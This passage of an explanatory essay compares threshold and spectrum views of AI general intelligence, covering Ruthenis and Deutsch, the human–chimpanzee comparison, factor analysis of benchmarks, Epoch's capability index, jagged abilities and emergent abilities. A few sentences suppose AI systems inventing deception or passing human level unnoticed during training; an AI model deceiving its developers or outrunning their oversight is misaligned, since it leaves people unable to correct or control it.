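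Another reader of the post objected to the number of assumptions. Someone who is 90% sure of each of ten independent premises should be only about 35% sure that all ten are true. Ruthenis replied that many parts of the argument do not depend on one another.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch reached a similar conclusion by another route in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people "universal explainers" because he thinks they can come to understand anything that has an explanation, by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses. In his view, this ability makes something a person, however little it knows.

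Deutsch supports the idea with other "jumps to universality" from history. Roman numerals need new symbols for larger numbers, whereas the Indian system, in which a digit's value depends on its position, can express any number with the same ten digits. A script with one sign per word needs a new sign for each new word, but an alphabet can spell new words with its existing letters. In such cases, people were making small improvements for limited purposes, and one more small improvement made the system universal, so gradual progress can produce a change in kind.

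Deutsch also argues that no mind could be incomprehensible to people in principle, because people could use computers to make up for its advantage in speed or memory and could learn any better ideas it had. An AGI would then be a person who might think faster than we do, but not a higher kind of being. Ruthenis agrees that no mind is of a higher kind than a general one, but still expects differences in degree to make an AGI dangerous. Ruthenis also ties general reasoning to the pursuit of goals, since each step must aim at some outcome, while Deutsch puts explanation first.

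Both arguments concern what a mind could do with unlimited time and paper. A person who would need ten thousand years to follow a proof can understand it only in theory. Universality in principle has little bearing on most forecasts of when AI will surpass people, because those forecasts concern work completed at a competitive cost.

### Why the effects may come later than the mechanism

Humans had brains of modern size for thousands of years before they built cities. Ruthenis expects a similar delay in AI, though perhaps a very short one, between when the general mechanism forms inside a system and when it affects what the system can do. In the meantime, the mechanism may have little computing power, and the system may use it rarely or poorly. Learned habits may also override it, as instinct often overrides a person's better judgement. Ruthenis calls a system in this condition a "weak" AGI.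 Almost all its behaviour still comes from older, specialised parts, so researchers who experiment on it mostly learn about those parts.

Ruthenis doubts that the delay would be long enough to use. Developers already train language models with far more computation than a minimal general mechanism would need, so once the mechanism formed, it might pass human level within a few steps of a single training run. Ruthenis compares this to "grokking", in which a neural network gradually assembles some internal machinery during training and its performance jumps when the machinery is complete. One commenter asked why the jump would not end below human level, which would leave developers time to study the system. Ruthenis answered that there is no particular reason for it to stop there, and that developers who did not recognise a weak AGI would keep training it.

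This distinction makes the view hard to test from outside. The mechanism may be present but too weak to produce a visible jump, and a model that performs impressively may be relying on a huge stock of specialised skills instead. Ruthenis gives the example of a model that reads "vulpnftj = -1" and correctly answers 2 when asked for 3 + vulpnftj, although it has almost certainly never seen that string used as a variable. Ruthenis suggests that the model is only filling a slot in a ready-made routine for variables, even though it appears to be learning. That routine might belong to a more abstract one for solving equations, and so on up to a routine for mathematical reasoning. A model with enough of these routines could handle almost any request without producing a new one. In psychologists' terms, it would have a great deal of crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge and skills) but no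 fluid intelligence (the ability to work out unfamiliar problems).

The obvious tests have the same problem. A model that plays a newly invented board game well may be drawing on similar games. Inventing a new science would be convincing, but most people could not do that either. Researchers could instead train a model only on texts written before a certain year and check whether it makes discoveries that people made later. If the period after the cutoff is short, combining existing ideas may be enough, particularly for a model that has read far more physics and biology than any one person. If the period is 80 years, only a genius would pass. The right length may be somewhere in between, but Ruthenis does not know how to find it.

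Ruthenis's own proposal is to lead a model through the later discoveries in an obscure branch of mathematics, in small steps that add up to a large advance. The model could reach the end only by building on what it had already worked out. Success would be evidence of fluid intelligence even if no single step was remarkable.

In a separate online exchange, a defender of the threshold view said it would count against the view if a model learned an unfamiliar game as complex as chess from written rules, played it as well as an average human beginner, and then did not improve explosively. The same person doubted that anyone could agree on how unfamiliar the game had to be, and had more hope for tools that examine a network's internal workings. Such tools might one day find the mechanism, but until then a forecaster cannot tell whether or when it formed.

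### The comparison with other apes

The main evidence from nature is the difference between people and chimpanzees. *General intelligence*, a reference article on the concept, notes that the two species share about 95% of their DNA and that a human brain is only three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a person can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure inside. People also developed relativity theory and space probes, though they did not evolve to do either. The article infers that many different human achievements draw on the same underlying abilities, which chimpanzees lack or have in a weaker form. Otherwise it would be a strange coincidence that one species can both prove Fermat's Last Theorem and land probes on Mars.

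These abilities are distinct from *g*, the general factor in human test scores, which concerns how people differ from one another. The article compares *g* to a "Fly-Q" calculated from the speed and turning radius of individual pigeons. Someone trying to build the first aeroplane needs to know how birds stay in the air at all, and a ranking of pigeons would not help much.

The article also separates generality from human level. People have specialised equipment for walking, throwing stones and outwitting one another, and a machine without it might be general but weaker than a person overall. The article's claim is more modest than Ruthenis's. It attributes the human advantage to an unknown number of new algorithms, improvements to old ones, and a bigger brain. It calls human thought "significantly more generally applicable" than a chimpanzee's, which is a statement of degree. The comparison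 with chimpanzees cannot establish a threshold by itself, because the species between our common ancestor and modern humans are all extinct, and intelligence may have risen gradually through them.

One reply, from AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, is that natural selection rewarded the ability to prosper physically and socially in the short term, not skill at mathematics or rocketry. It is unclear that humans were disproportionately better at prospering in this way than earlier hominids. Chimpanzees may be hopeless at engineering partly because evolution never selected them for it. If it had, an animal with a chimpanzee-sized brain might have done human things somewhat worse than humans do. AI developers select directly for the abilities they want, so they should expect such intermediate stages even if evolution seemed to skip them.

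The other reply is that the achievements belong to groups. No individual could design a space probe without the mathematics, metallurgy and writing of earlier generations. In the discussion of Ruthenis's post, cfoster0 argued that humans and other animals learn in similar basic ways, and that humans became more capable because language let them keep and share what they learned. Another reader cited books by Joseph Henrich, who writes that people gradually became better at handling abstract problems as they acquired new tools and concepts.

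Ruthenis answered that language and culture themselves require the general mechanism, because an animal has no use for a new abstract idea unless it can plan with it. Animals learn about a fruit by eating it, whereas a person can learn a game from a description and work out some good moves before playing. But cfoster0 pointed out that an animal without language could not receive the description, even if it had the same ability to plan. A third commenter asked why more species had not developed at least an ape-like version of culture if culture was all that was missing. They suspected that humans had some initial mental advantage, which then grew as genes and culture shaped each other. Another thought the initial advantage might have been hands good for using tools.

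The culture explanation accounts for the size of the human lead without a special mechanism, but it does not rule one out. Comparing individual humans and apes on abilities that depend little on teaching would provide better evidence. AI Impacts lists this comparison among the questions that could still make the argument from human evolution compelling.

### A low bar and smooth trends

In the same discussion, cfoster0 also objected to the analogy with Turing-completeness, because even very simple systems can be Turing-complete. Examples include a computer with a single type of instruction and Rule 110, a row of cells that turn on or off according to their own state and that of their two neighbours. Ordinary computers crossed this threshold decades ago, and further progress came from more memory and better programs. If general intelligence is similar, recurrent neural networks (networks with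 a form of memory) may already have had it in 1995, without dramatic consequences.

Ruthenis replied that Turing-completeness is only a prerequisite for general intelligence, which also needs a way of planning that can use any new idea as soon as the system forms it. Suppose someone loses all memory of noughts and crosses, hears the rules again and has an hour to think before playing against a machine that moves at random. The person can work out from the rules that the centre square is valuable, without practising by trial and error. Ruthenis thinks this ability is useful only in a system that already has a detailed picture of the world, which would explain why small early networks did not develop it.

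That makes the claim more plausible but weakens the analogy. Ruthenis says that general intelligence inherits its all-or-nothing character from Turing-completeness, but a graded ability can depend on an all-or-nothing condition. An animal must be alive to run, for example, but running speed comes in degrees. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, plans over every computable model of its surroundings. cfoster0 noted that attempts to build limited versions of it had not produced a matching leap in performance. A plan's quality also depends on which ideas a system has and how quickly it can search through them, and both can improve gradually.

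Another commenter accepted that universality is binary but still expected no jump in ability. A system's learned rules might steadily become more complex and general, and the system would count as universal once they passed a certain level. Its abilities just before and after that point could be almost the same.

Another reader illustrated this with the geometric series a + ar + ar² + …, which sums to a/(1 − r) when r is below 1. The term a can represent an initial idea, and r the average number of further ideas each idea leads to.

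| r | Total | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2a | (first row) |
| 0.6 | 2.5a | 0.5a |
| 0.7 | 3.3a | 0.8a |
| 0.8 | 5a | 1.7a |
| 0.9 | 10a | 5a |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

A series that levels off differs in kind from one that grows for ever. But equal increases in r bring growing returns well before r reaches 1, so an observer would have some warning. The same formula fits the cultural account of human evolution. If each generation keeps a share r of what the previous one knew and adds an amount a, its stock of knowledge levels off at a/(1 − r). Raising r from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies that stock by ten. A slightly better memory or slightly clearer speech could therefore lead to a large difference in achievement.

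Ruthenis expects a jump because a universal system can sustain its own progress, using each new idea to form the next without waiting for experiments or further training. The commenter who expected smooth trends agreed that this would be a new feedback loop, but saw no reason for it to be much stronger than existing ones, such as AI tools that help researchers build better AI. Ruthenis pointed to protein folding, where AI used existing data to find better prediction methods than people had. If other sciences contain similar unused information, a system could advance quickly by thought alone. How much they contain is an empirical question that remains open even if universality is binary.

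### What the view predicted about language models

In 2023 Ruthenis estimated a less than 2% chance that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had any general mechanism, because the model's ideas seemed stale and included no scientific breakthroughs. Ruthenis expected that enlarging such models alone would become prohibitively expensive before it produced AGI, but that one more advance in design might be enough, probably within ten years. Ruthenis also argued that a specialist system could not be useful without being a general intelligence, because a system that could invent new fields of mathematics would also have what it needed to invent deception, and one that could not would be of little use.

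Ruthenis (2025) made more detailed predictions that March in *A Bear Case*. Language models would improve mainly where a computer could easily check their answers. Ruthenis wrote that they still lost track of long tasks as badly as GPT-3.5-era models, and that longer chains of reasoning would probably not lead to "math being solved". Reports of AI producing innovations by itself would turn out to be misleading or selective. Ruthenis acknowledged that if mathematics was solved after all, the other predictions might fail too.

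In November 2026, Claude produced a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Alpöge found the Riemann proof with its help. A model that lost track as badly as GPT-3.5 could not have achieved either result. The two results come much closer to Ruthenis's exception than *A Bear Case* predicted, though they do not amount to solving mathematics. In March 2026, the computer scientist Donald Knuth had learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. He called it a dramatic advance in "creative problem solving" and said he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI (quoted in Willison 2026).

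People may still have supplied the crucial ideas. In an earlier case, Ruthenis argued that scientists had done about 90% of the work by choosing a problem they knew to be within reach, and had then picked the right answer from several that the model offered. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) likewise warns that a simple prompt can hide the expertise involved in choosing the problem, training the model or checking the result. For the Riemann hypothesis, it quotes an account in which an Anthropic employee who was not a mathematician asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the problem and left the mathematical choices to the model. Choosing the problem took no special insight, since it was among the most famous in mathematics, and Lean checked the proof. Expertise may still have entered through training, and Alpöge is a professional mathematician. But people's choice of problem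 and answers cannot explain this result as it might explain the earlier one.

The 2023 version of the view allows two explanations of the proof. If Claude lacks the general mechanism, then a system without it can do first-rate intellectual work, and there is a middle ground between having general intelligence and lacking it, which the view denied. If Claude has the mechanism, the expected leap has not happened in every kind of work, since Fable 5.2 still fell short of the human professional on more than half of its freelance projects. The delay between the mechanism and its full effects would then be long enough for people to notice and study, which Ruthenis thought unlikely.

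A later version avoids this problem. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers*, a 2025 post in the same tradition, argued before the Riemann proof that language models could automate formal mathematics without becoming AGIs. A person can keep only about seven things in mind at once and learn a limited number of theorems in a lifetime. A model can work with far more material and recall obscure results, so it may find a proof by combining known pieces where a person would have to invent a new concept. On this account, the Riemann proof is not evidence of general intelligence, but inventing something like information theory or category theory would be.

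The post compares language models to sleepwalkers, because they seem to respond to problems they remember and not to the one in front of them. It assigns rough probabilities to four possibilities:

| Scenario | Do language models have general intelligence? | What follows | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already awake | Yes | Steady progress to superintelligence | 5% |
| Impending awakening | Not yet, but they will | A sudden jump when they acquire it | 10% |
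| Sleepwalking singularity | Never, but they can automate research on language models | Fast progress to a powerful, very uneven system | 5% |
| Dead to the world | Never, and they cannot automate that research | AGI needs a different design | 80% |

The post also predicted that models would remain a baffling mixture, able to complete enormous tasks of a familiar kind but failing simple trick questions. The results of November 2026 fit that prediction fairly well, but they are weak evidence for a threshold because people who reject a single scale of intelligence also expect models to have both strengths and weaknesses.

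The surviving versions of this view do not claim that difficult and valuable work requires general intelligence. *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026) still holds that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, will not lead to transformative AI, but predicts that they will speed up the search for a design that will. A commenter on that post doubts that language models could ever create a new branch of mathematics, and a model that did so would count heavily against this version. Language models might also acquire the mechanism suddenly, and a simultaneous jump in many unrelated abilities would support that version. AI Impacts finds that large jumps are rare in technology generally, so a forecaster would need a specific reason to expect one here. If the threshold is as low as cfoster0 suggested, AI crossed it long ago, and it has no bearing on when AI will surpass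 people. Deutsch's argument also survives, because it sets no date and does not depend on how many theorems a machine can prove.

If AGI needs a new design, the trend in current models' scores is a poor guide to when it will arrive. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* suggests that theoretical breakthroughs follow a memoryless distribution, meaning the chance of one in the coming year is the same however long people have already waited. The post also treats a ten-year wait as implausibly long. Together, these statements imply an early date. With a median wait of five years, a memoryless distribution leaves a 25% chance that the breakthrough takes more than ten. For that chance to be 5%, the median would have to be about 2.3 years. The post offers no evidence for such a short wait and describes its estimates as based on "vibes".

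## Whether AI abilities fit on one scale

The spectrum and threshold views both assume that every system can be placed on one line, and the threshold view adds that a new kind of ability begins at some point on it. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue that there is no such line. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. An intelligence is more general if it can achieve a broader range of goals in a broader range of environments. They accept that this is a matter of degree, but argue that combining the degrees into one number requires arbitrary choices. They also reject the idea that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it.

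They criticize the usual sequence from narrow AI through human-level AGI to superintelligence. They call human-level intelligence a "shifting, vague, and arguably unprincipled standard". It shifts because people stop counting an achievement as a sign of intelligence once machines manage it, as happened with chess. It is vague because nobody knows how to weigh a system's strengths against its weaknesses. An evaluator could list every type of task, weight each one, and add a rule that gross incompetence at an important task lowers the total. The result might be an intelligence of 3.56, but another evaluator with equally sensible rules would get a very different figure.

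The human standard is arguably unprincipled because it uses one species' pattern of abilities to measure all others. People learn languages easily but reason poorly about abstract propositions, hold little in working memory and forget much of what they learn. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, yet nobody proposes them as the standard.

A real, measurable capacity behind all these performances would determine how to weight them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that one exists. They see no reason to treat picking out objects in a cluttered room and solving a verbal puzzle as parts of one thing, though both take very complex processing. Legg and Hutter's formula has the same weighting problem, which also affects their ideal agent, AIXI. Genewein and colleagues note that a more specialised program may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks.

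### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it resembles ours, in what it does or how it works inside. AI is "strange" because it combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns that people do not expect, sometimes within a single subject.

Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people notice nothing, yet an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, mislabels it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the image that people cannot see. Critics have taken such errors as proof that these programs understand nothing, but people have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, and nobody concludes from those that humans lack general intelligence.

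A single bizarre mistake or brilliant success is therefore weak evidence about the rest of a system's abilities. For example, language models score above the human average on some IQ tests. Skill at such puzzles may go along with other abilities in people, but it need not do so in AI systems. Claims about AI can still be refuted, because the argument applies only to failures on a single task or a small range of tasks. Failures across a broad set of tests would still count.

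Whether AI abilities fit on one scale also affects what forecasters should watch for. Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider, who argues that superintelligence could arrive before any machine is indistinguishable from a normal person on ordinary tasks. Anyone who waits for such a machine as a warning may never see one.

### The same argument applied to size

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017) is a parody that offers seven arguments against the possibility of machines larger than people. One is that it's unclear what "human-level largeness" could mean, because height, weight and volume are different things, people vary in all of them, and there are infinitely many other ways to measure size. On this argument, future machines will surely be larger than humans on some measures and smaller on others, "just as they are today". Something must be wrong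 with the argument, because machines larger than people, such as cargo ships, already exist.

If one thing is ahead of another on every measure people care about, it is ahead overall, even when it's unclear how much each measure should count. A cargo ship exceeds a person in height, length, weight and volume, so it is larger however anyone weights those measures.

They do matter before then. A three-metre ladder is taller than any person but might weigh only 15 kg. Suppose that manufacturers began with very short ladders of the same proportions and doubled their length every ten years. The ladders would become taller than a 1.7-metre person about 16 years before they became heavier than a 70 kg person, because weight grows with the cube of length and a 70 kg ladder would be five metres long. Ladders would clearly outgrow people, but there would be no single date when they did. The parody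 therefore refutes the claim that machines cannot surpass people because intelligence has many dimensions, but not the claim that the date depends on the measure.

The AGI Friday newsletter post *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* uses the parody to defend the idea that AI could leap past the human range. It proposes defining AGI as the point when people can no longer identify any way in which AI is less capable than they are. This definition avoids having to weight different abilities, but it sets the latest possible date for AGI. The post concedes that even adult humans are not smarter than chimpanzees in every way. It argues that the important difference is that humans can reshape the world, while chimpanzees survive because humans let them. By that reasoning, AI could be dangerous well before it met the post's definition of AGI.

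The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, who helped work out the post's argument, still disagrees on one point. He expects AI systems to keep doing some things that look incredibly dumb and harm their own aims, however skilled they become. They may learn to avoid their weak spots, as people turn on a light before entering a dark room, but a system with a very large project will run into some of them anyway.

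The comparison with size also relies on measures of size usually rising together. A ladder that grows longer without changing shape also gets heavier. Whether AI abilities rise together in the same way is an empirical question.

### How factor analysis works

Researchers begin with a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Two columns correlate if the models that do well on one also tend to do well on the other. A correlation of 0 means there is no such tendency, and 1 means the scores fall exactly on a rising line. If all the columns correlate strongly, one number per model is enough to reproduce most of the table.

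A method called principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the columns that does this best, and reports what share of the variation in the table it accounts for. Factor analysis proper is a close relative that first sets aside the variation peculiar to each benchmark. In the simplest case, where every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation r and there are k benchmarks, the share of the first component is

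(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

The first principal component explains 1/12 of the variance, or about 8%, if 12 benchmarks are unrelated, and 81% if they all correlate at 0.79. Even random numbers have a first component, so researchers run the same analysis on random or shuffled data and keep only the components that explain more variance than their counterparts in that data.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that when people take a set of mental tests, the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores. This is the statistical basis for the general factor *g*. Krakauer separates this well-established pattern from the claim that a single mental capacity causes it. Tests would also correlate if each drew on many small skills, some of them shared with other tests.

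### One factor among models

The general factor is stronger in AI models than in people. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed scores from Artificial Analysis, a website that runs the same tests on models from many companies. Ninety-six model configurations (one model at one effort setting) had scores on all 12 benchmarks, which ranged from science questions to paid professional work. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation, and no second component accounted for more than would be expected in random data. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Its scores came from the same website, so the second result is only partly independent of the first.

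These figures are good evidence for a common scale among models on standard tests, but part of the common factor reflects the passage of time. Newer models do better than older ones at nearly everything, which makes any two benchmarks correlate. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the factor. When Zhu adjusted for date, the factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the margin of error was wide enough that the true fall could be zero.

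Zhu also hid each of the four benchmarks of professional and practical work in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11. A plain average of the others accounted for 77% of the variation. Three factors accounted for 81%, and they also predicted most of the remaining eight benchmarks better than the average did. This advantage disappeared with a different family of prediction methods, but those methods fitted the data less well. One number therefore captures most of the difference between the models, but probably not all of it.

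Krakauer studied 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 to see whether the general factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024. After September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering began to appear, it accounted for 64%. But the first figure comes from eight models and the second from four, and four models on four benchmarks are too few for any statistical test.

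A firmer comparison, on five benchmarks, shows a fall from 92% to 77% between two groups of seven models each. Both figures are above the roughly 58% that shuffled data reach one time in twenty with so few models. The second group dates from April to September 2024, before most reasoning models, and Krakauer attributes the fall to companies having begun to specialise. However, average scores also rose from 59% to 80%, and models differ less as they approach the maximum on a test, which can weaken correlations without any specialisation.

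Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs. After he subtracts it, the remaining correlations among the five benchmarks average −0.24, as if models that gain in one ability lose in another. But the subtraction itself would produce almost the same number. Because all five benchmarks contribute nearly equally to the factor, removing it is much like removing each model's own average. Each model's remaining scores must then sum to about zero, and five equally variable quantities that sum to zero have an average correlation of −0.25. The way the benchmarks group after the subtraction is more informative. Competition mathematics groups with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic groups with coding.

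The choice of tests also matters. In *AGC-Bench* (2026), a single factor accounted for 81.5% of the variation across 83 models and six creative domains, although one might expect models to differ in more than one way on creative work. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) compared 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for only 47% of the variation and three factors for 77%. Scores on one benchmark tended to fall as scores on the others in its group rose, because models that refuse requests strictly do worse on it. A defender of the single scale could reply that strictness is a matter of policy, not intelligence. That may be right, but it means deciding which tests count as measures of intelligence before running the analysis.

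In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tested several possible structures of ability on more than 4,000 entries in a public ranking of open models. A general factor combined with a separate factor for each benchmark best predicted answers it had not used. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this structure scored 0.95, against 0.90 for a general factor alone. Hardy and colleagues warn that many entries are modified copies of a few base models. The entries therefore carry much less information than the same number of unrelated systems would.

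### How a capability index is built

If one factor accounts for most of the differences between models, a single number for each model should be useful. Epoch AI publishes such a capability index, using a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe. The method solves a practical problem. A benchmark that challenges one generation of models is too easy for the next, so old and new models seldom have informative scores on the same test. Ho and colleagues link the tests through the models that took several of them, on the assumption that

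score = σ(α × (C − D))

- C is the capability of the model.
- D is the difficulty of the benchmark.
- α is the slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty.
- σ is an S-shaped curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which keeps every score between 0 and 100%.

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Chess websites similarly rate puzzles as well as players. A computer adjusts the values of C, D and α until the predicted scores match the actual scores as closely as possible. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

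GPT-4, from March 2023, scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5. The predictions depend only on the difference between capability (C) and difficulty (D), so the zero point is arbitrary, as on other interval scales. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of one benchmark.

The index predicts how long a task AI models can complete fairly well, although nobody designed it to do so. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes with a stated success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from the index to the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60% of METR's models and checked it on the rest. The index accounted for 85% of the variation, while the median for individual benchmarks was 62%. The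 fitted curves also reproduce the benchmark scores fairly well, accounting for 81% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 40 recorded scores.

The errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the index predicted on a test of repairing software, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On a test with images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI analysed nearly the same data and found a second component, which he called "Claudiness", that combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Coding scores would therefore be more useful than the index to a company that wants software repaired.

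Ho and colleagues say that no single number can fully describe a model. Their method also counts a benchmark's questions double if someone splits it into two halves of similar difficulty and enters them separately. Their collection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. A different collection would give different capability scores, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument implies, though the strong general factor suggests that most of the ranking would stay the same.

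### Why a general factor does not show that models match people

All 179 test-takers used to build the index were AI models. A general factor describes how those models differ from one another, so we can't infer from it how models compare with people.

| Test | Older model | Newer model | Typical person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | 60 | 90 | 20 |
| Writing code | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| Science questions | 70 | 95 | 40 |
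| Keeping track of objects in a scene | 20 | 40 | 95 |
| **Average** | **50** | **76** | **46** |

The newer model does better than the older one on every test. If we added a hundred more models whose scores lay on the straight line between these two, one factor would account for all of the variation. Yet all of these models would be far worse than a person at keeping track of objects. The calculation doesn't use the typical person's scores in the last column, so the factor would be just as strong if that person scored 5 or 100 on the object-tracking test.

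Both models beat the person on average, so an evaluator who looked only at the averages would conclude that AI had already passed human level with the older model. The object tracking score rose by 20 points from the older model to the newer one. At that rate, AI would need almost three more generations to reach the person's score of 95, and by then its scores on the other three tests would have reached the maximum.

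Theorem proving and object tracking correlate perfectly across the two models. Adding the person as a third test-taker changes the correlation to −0.76, because the person is the worst at proving theorems and the best at tracking objects, so a single factor can no longer describe all three.

We would expect models to resemble one another in this way because companies train them on overlapping collections of internet text, mostly use the same type of network, and aim for high scores on the same well-known benchmarks. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, estimated the level of six AI systems on 18 mental abilities, such as working memory and understanding other minds. Levels varied more between abilities than between model families, much like the two columns in the example.

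Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models and small groups of volunteers three tests that psychologists use. The tasks were to find the missing piece of a pattern, search boxes for hidden tokens, and sort cards by a rule that changes without notice. The models' results correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks, so the usual ranking of models held here as well. But most models did not find the same things hard as people did. When the researchers ranked the test conditions by how hard they were for each person and model, the rankings for two people typically correlated at 0.79. GPT-5's ranking correlated with people's at 0.72 and Gemini 3 Pro's at 0.79, while the correlations for the other eight models were close to zero or negative.

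People and models had different difficulties with the token search. People mainly struggled to remember which boxes they had opened, and with a written record they scored 0.98 out of 1. The models always had this record, but several still scored near zero on the hard version with pictures. Adding a description in words, which contained no new information, raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99. The two models that resembled people were among the strongest, so models may become more human-like as they improve, but two models and 11 volunteers are too few to establish that.

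### Where uneven profiles come from

Uneven AI abilities are commonly called "jagged", a term from a 2023 field experiment with management consultants by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues. AI help substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) adds that the unevenness is often local. A small change in phrasing or formatting can turn a right answer into a wrong one, so a model with an excellent average may still be hard to use.

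Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, trace the unevenness to training data. Models learn mostly from what people write, which records the results of thinking better than the thinking itself. People rarely write down how they notice that they are on the wrong track, so the training data contains few examples of it. Mineault and colleagues asked three leading models of late 2025 for a web page for practising three chess problems, each with a checkmate in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code for a board with draggable pieces, then filled it with impossible positions. A beginner might have struggled to code the dragging but would have checked the problems. One of the models kept repeating its mistake even though its program had loaded a chess library that could have caught it.

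Mineault and colleagues also find that the benchmarks companies publish with new models seldom test such abilities. This further weakens the case for a single scale, because a factor summarises only the tests included in the analysis. If an ability isn't tested, models can do badly at it without lowering the share of the variation in scores that the factor explains.

But the missing abilities are hard to identify. Mineault and colleagues say that models lack cognitive flexibility, the ability to change approach when circumstances change. Yet Haznitrama and colleagues found that more models reached the human range on the card-sorting test, a standard measure of this ability, than on the other two tests. A model can apparently switch rules when sorting cards and still persist with a failing plan in a programming task. Human categories of ability may not fit machines, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel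 would expect of a strange intelligence.

If thin data cause the gaps, developers can close them one at a time by finding or making better data. Mineault and colleagues allow that newer models may already manage the chess page. Chilson and Schwitzgebel can accept such progress, because they predict only that some weaknesses, which they do not specify, will remain as long as machines are built differently from people. Their prediction would fail if a wide search no longer found anything that AI does worse than people. AGI Friday would also count that result as the arrival of AGI.

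## How gradual progress can produce sudden change

AI's effects can arrive abruptly even if no system ever changes in kind and the average score climbs smoothly for years, as it may if developers close the gaps in AI's abilities one at a time. Some tasks are worth nothing until every step is right, a process can run no faster than the people it still needs, and AI can speed up the research that improves AI. Any of these can turn gradual progress into sudden change.

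### Tasks that fail on one mistake

Suppose a task has ten steps, one mistake ruins it, and mistakes at different steps are independent. A model with 90% accuracy per step completes the task about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). At 99% accuracy per step, it completes the task about 90% of the time.

| Accuracy per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | almost 0 |
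| 80% | 11% | almost 0 |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Raising the accuracy per step from 50% to 80% adds only 11 points to the ten-step success rate, while the much smaller rise from 90% to 99% adds 55. On the hundred-step task, a user would notice no progress until accuracy was well above 90%, and would then see the model go from useless to reliable. By contrast, the length of task that the model completes half the time increases steadily, from about 7 steps at 90% accuracy to 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%.

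This arithmetic is central to a dispute about language models. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported "emergent abilities". By their definition, given in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model performs no better than chance until it reaches a certain scale, and much better after that. One of their examples, described in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), is modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face. Small models could not do it, but accuracy suddenly began to rise once training used more than 10²² arithmetic operations.

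In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Under exact-match scoring, an answer earns a point only if every token is right, so a long answer behaves like the hundred-step task in the table. When they switched to measures that give partial credit, such as the probability the model assigns to the correct tokens, most of the curves became smooth. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simpler case. If a hidden score rises steadily with the logarithm of a model's size and the test has a pass mark, the result goes from 0 to 1 when the score crosses the mark, although nothing unusual happens to the model at that size.

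Critics replied that some jumps remain even when tests give partial credit. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists examples, including modular arithmetic and translation from French to English. It also questions the statistic that sceptics used to count emergent abilities, which divides the total gain by the median step between models. For four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the result is 85/10 = 8.5, which is too low to count as emergence even though the last model is far ahead of the others.

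*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the scoring explanation on multiple-choice exams. It replaced right-or-wrong marks with the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, and then with a measure of squared error. On both measures, performance improved only after the model's pre-training loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, had fallen below a certain level. This shows that the ability starts to develop at a particular point, though it may still develop slowly from there.

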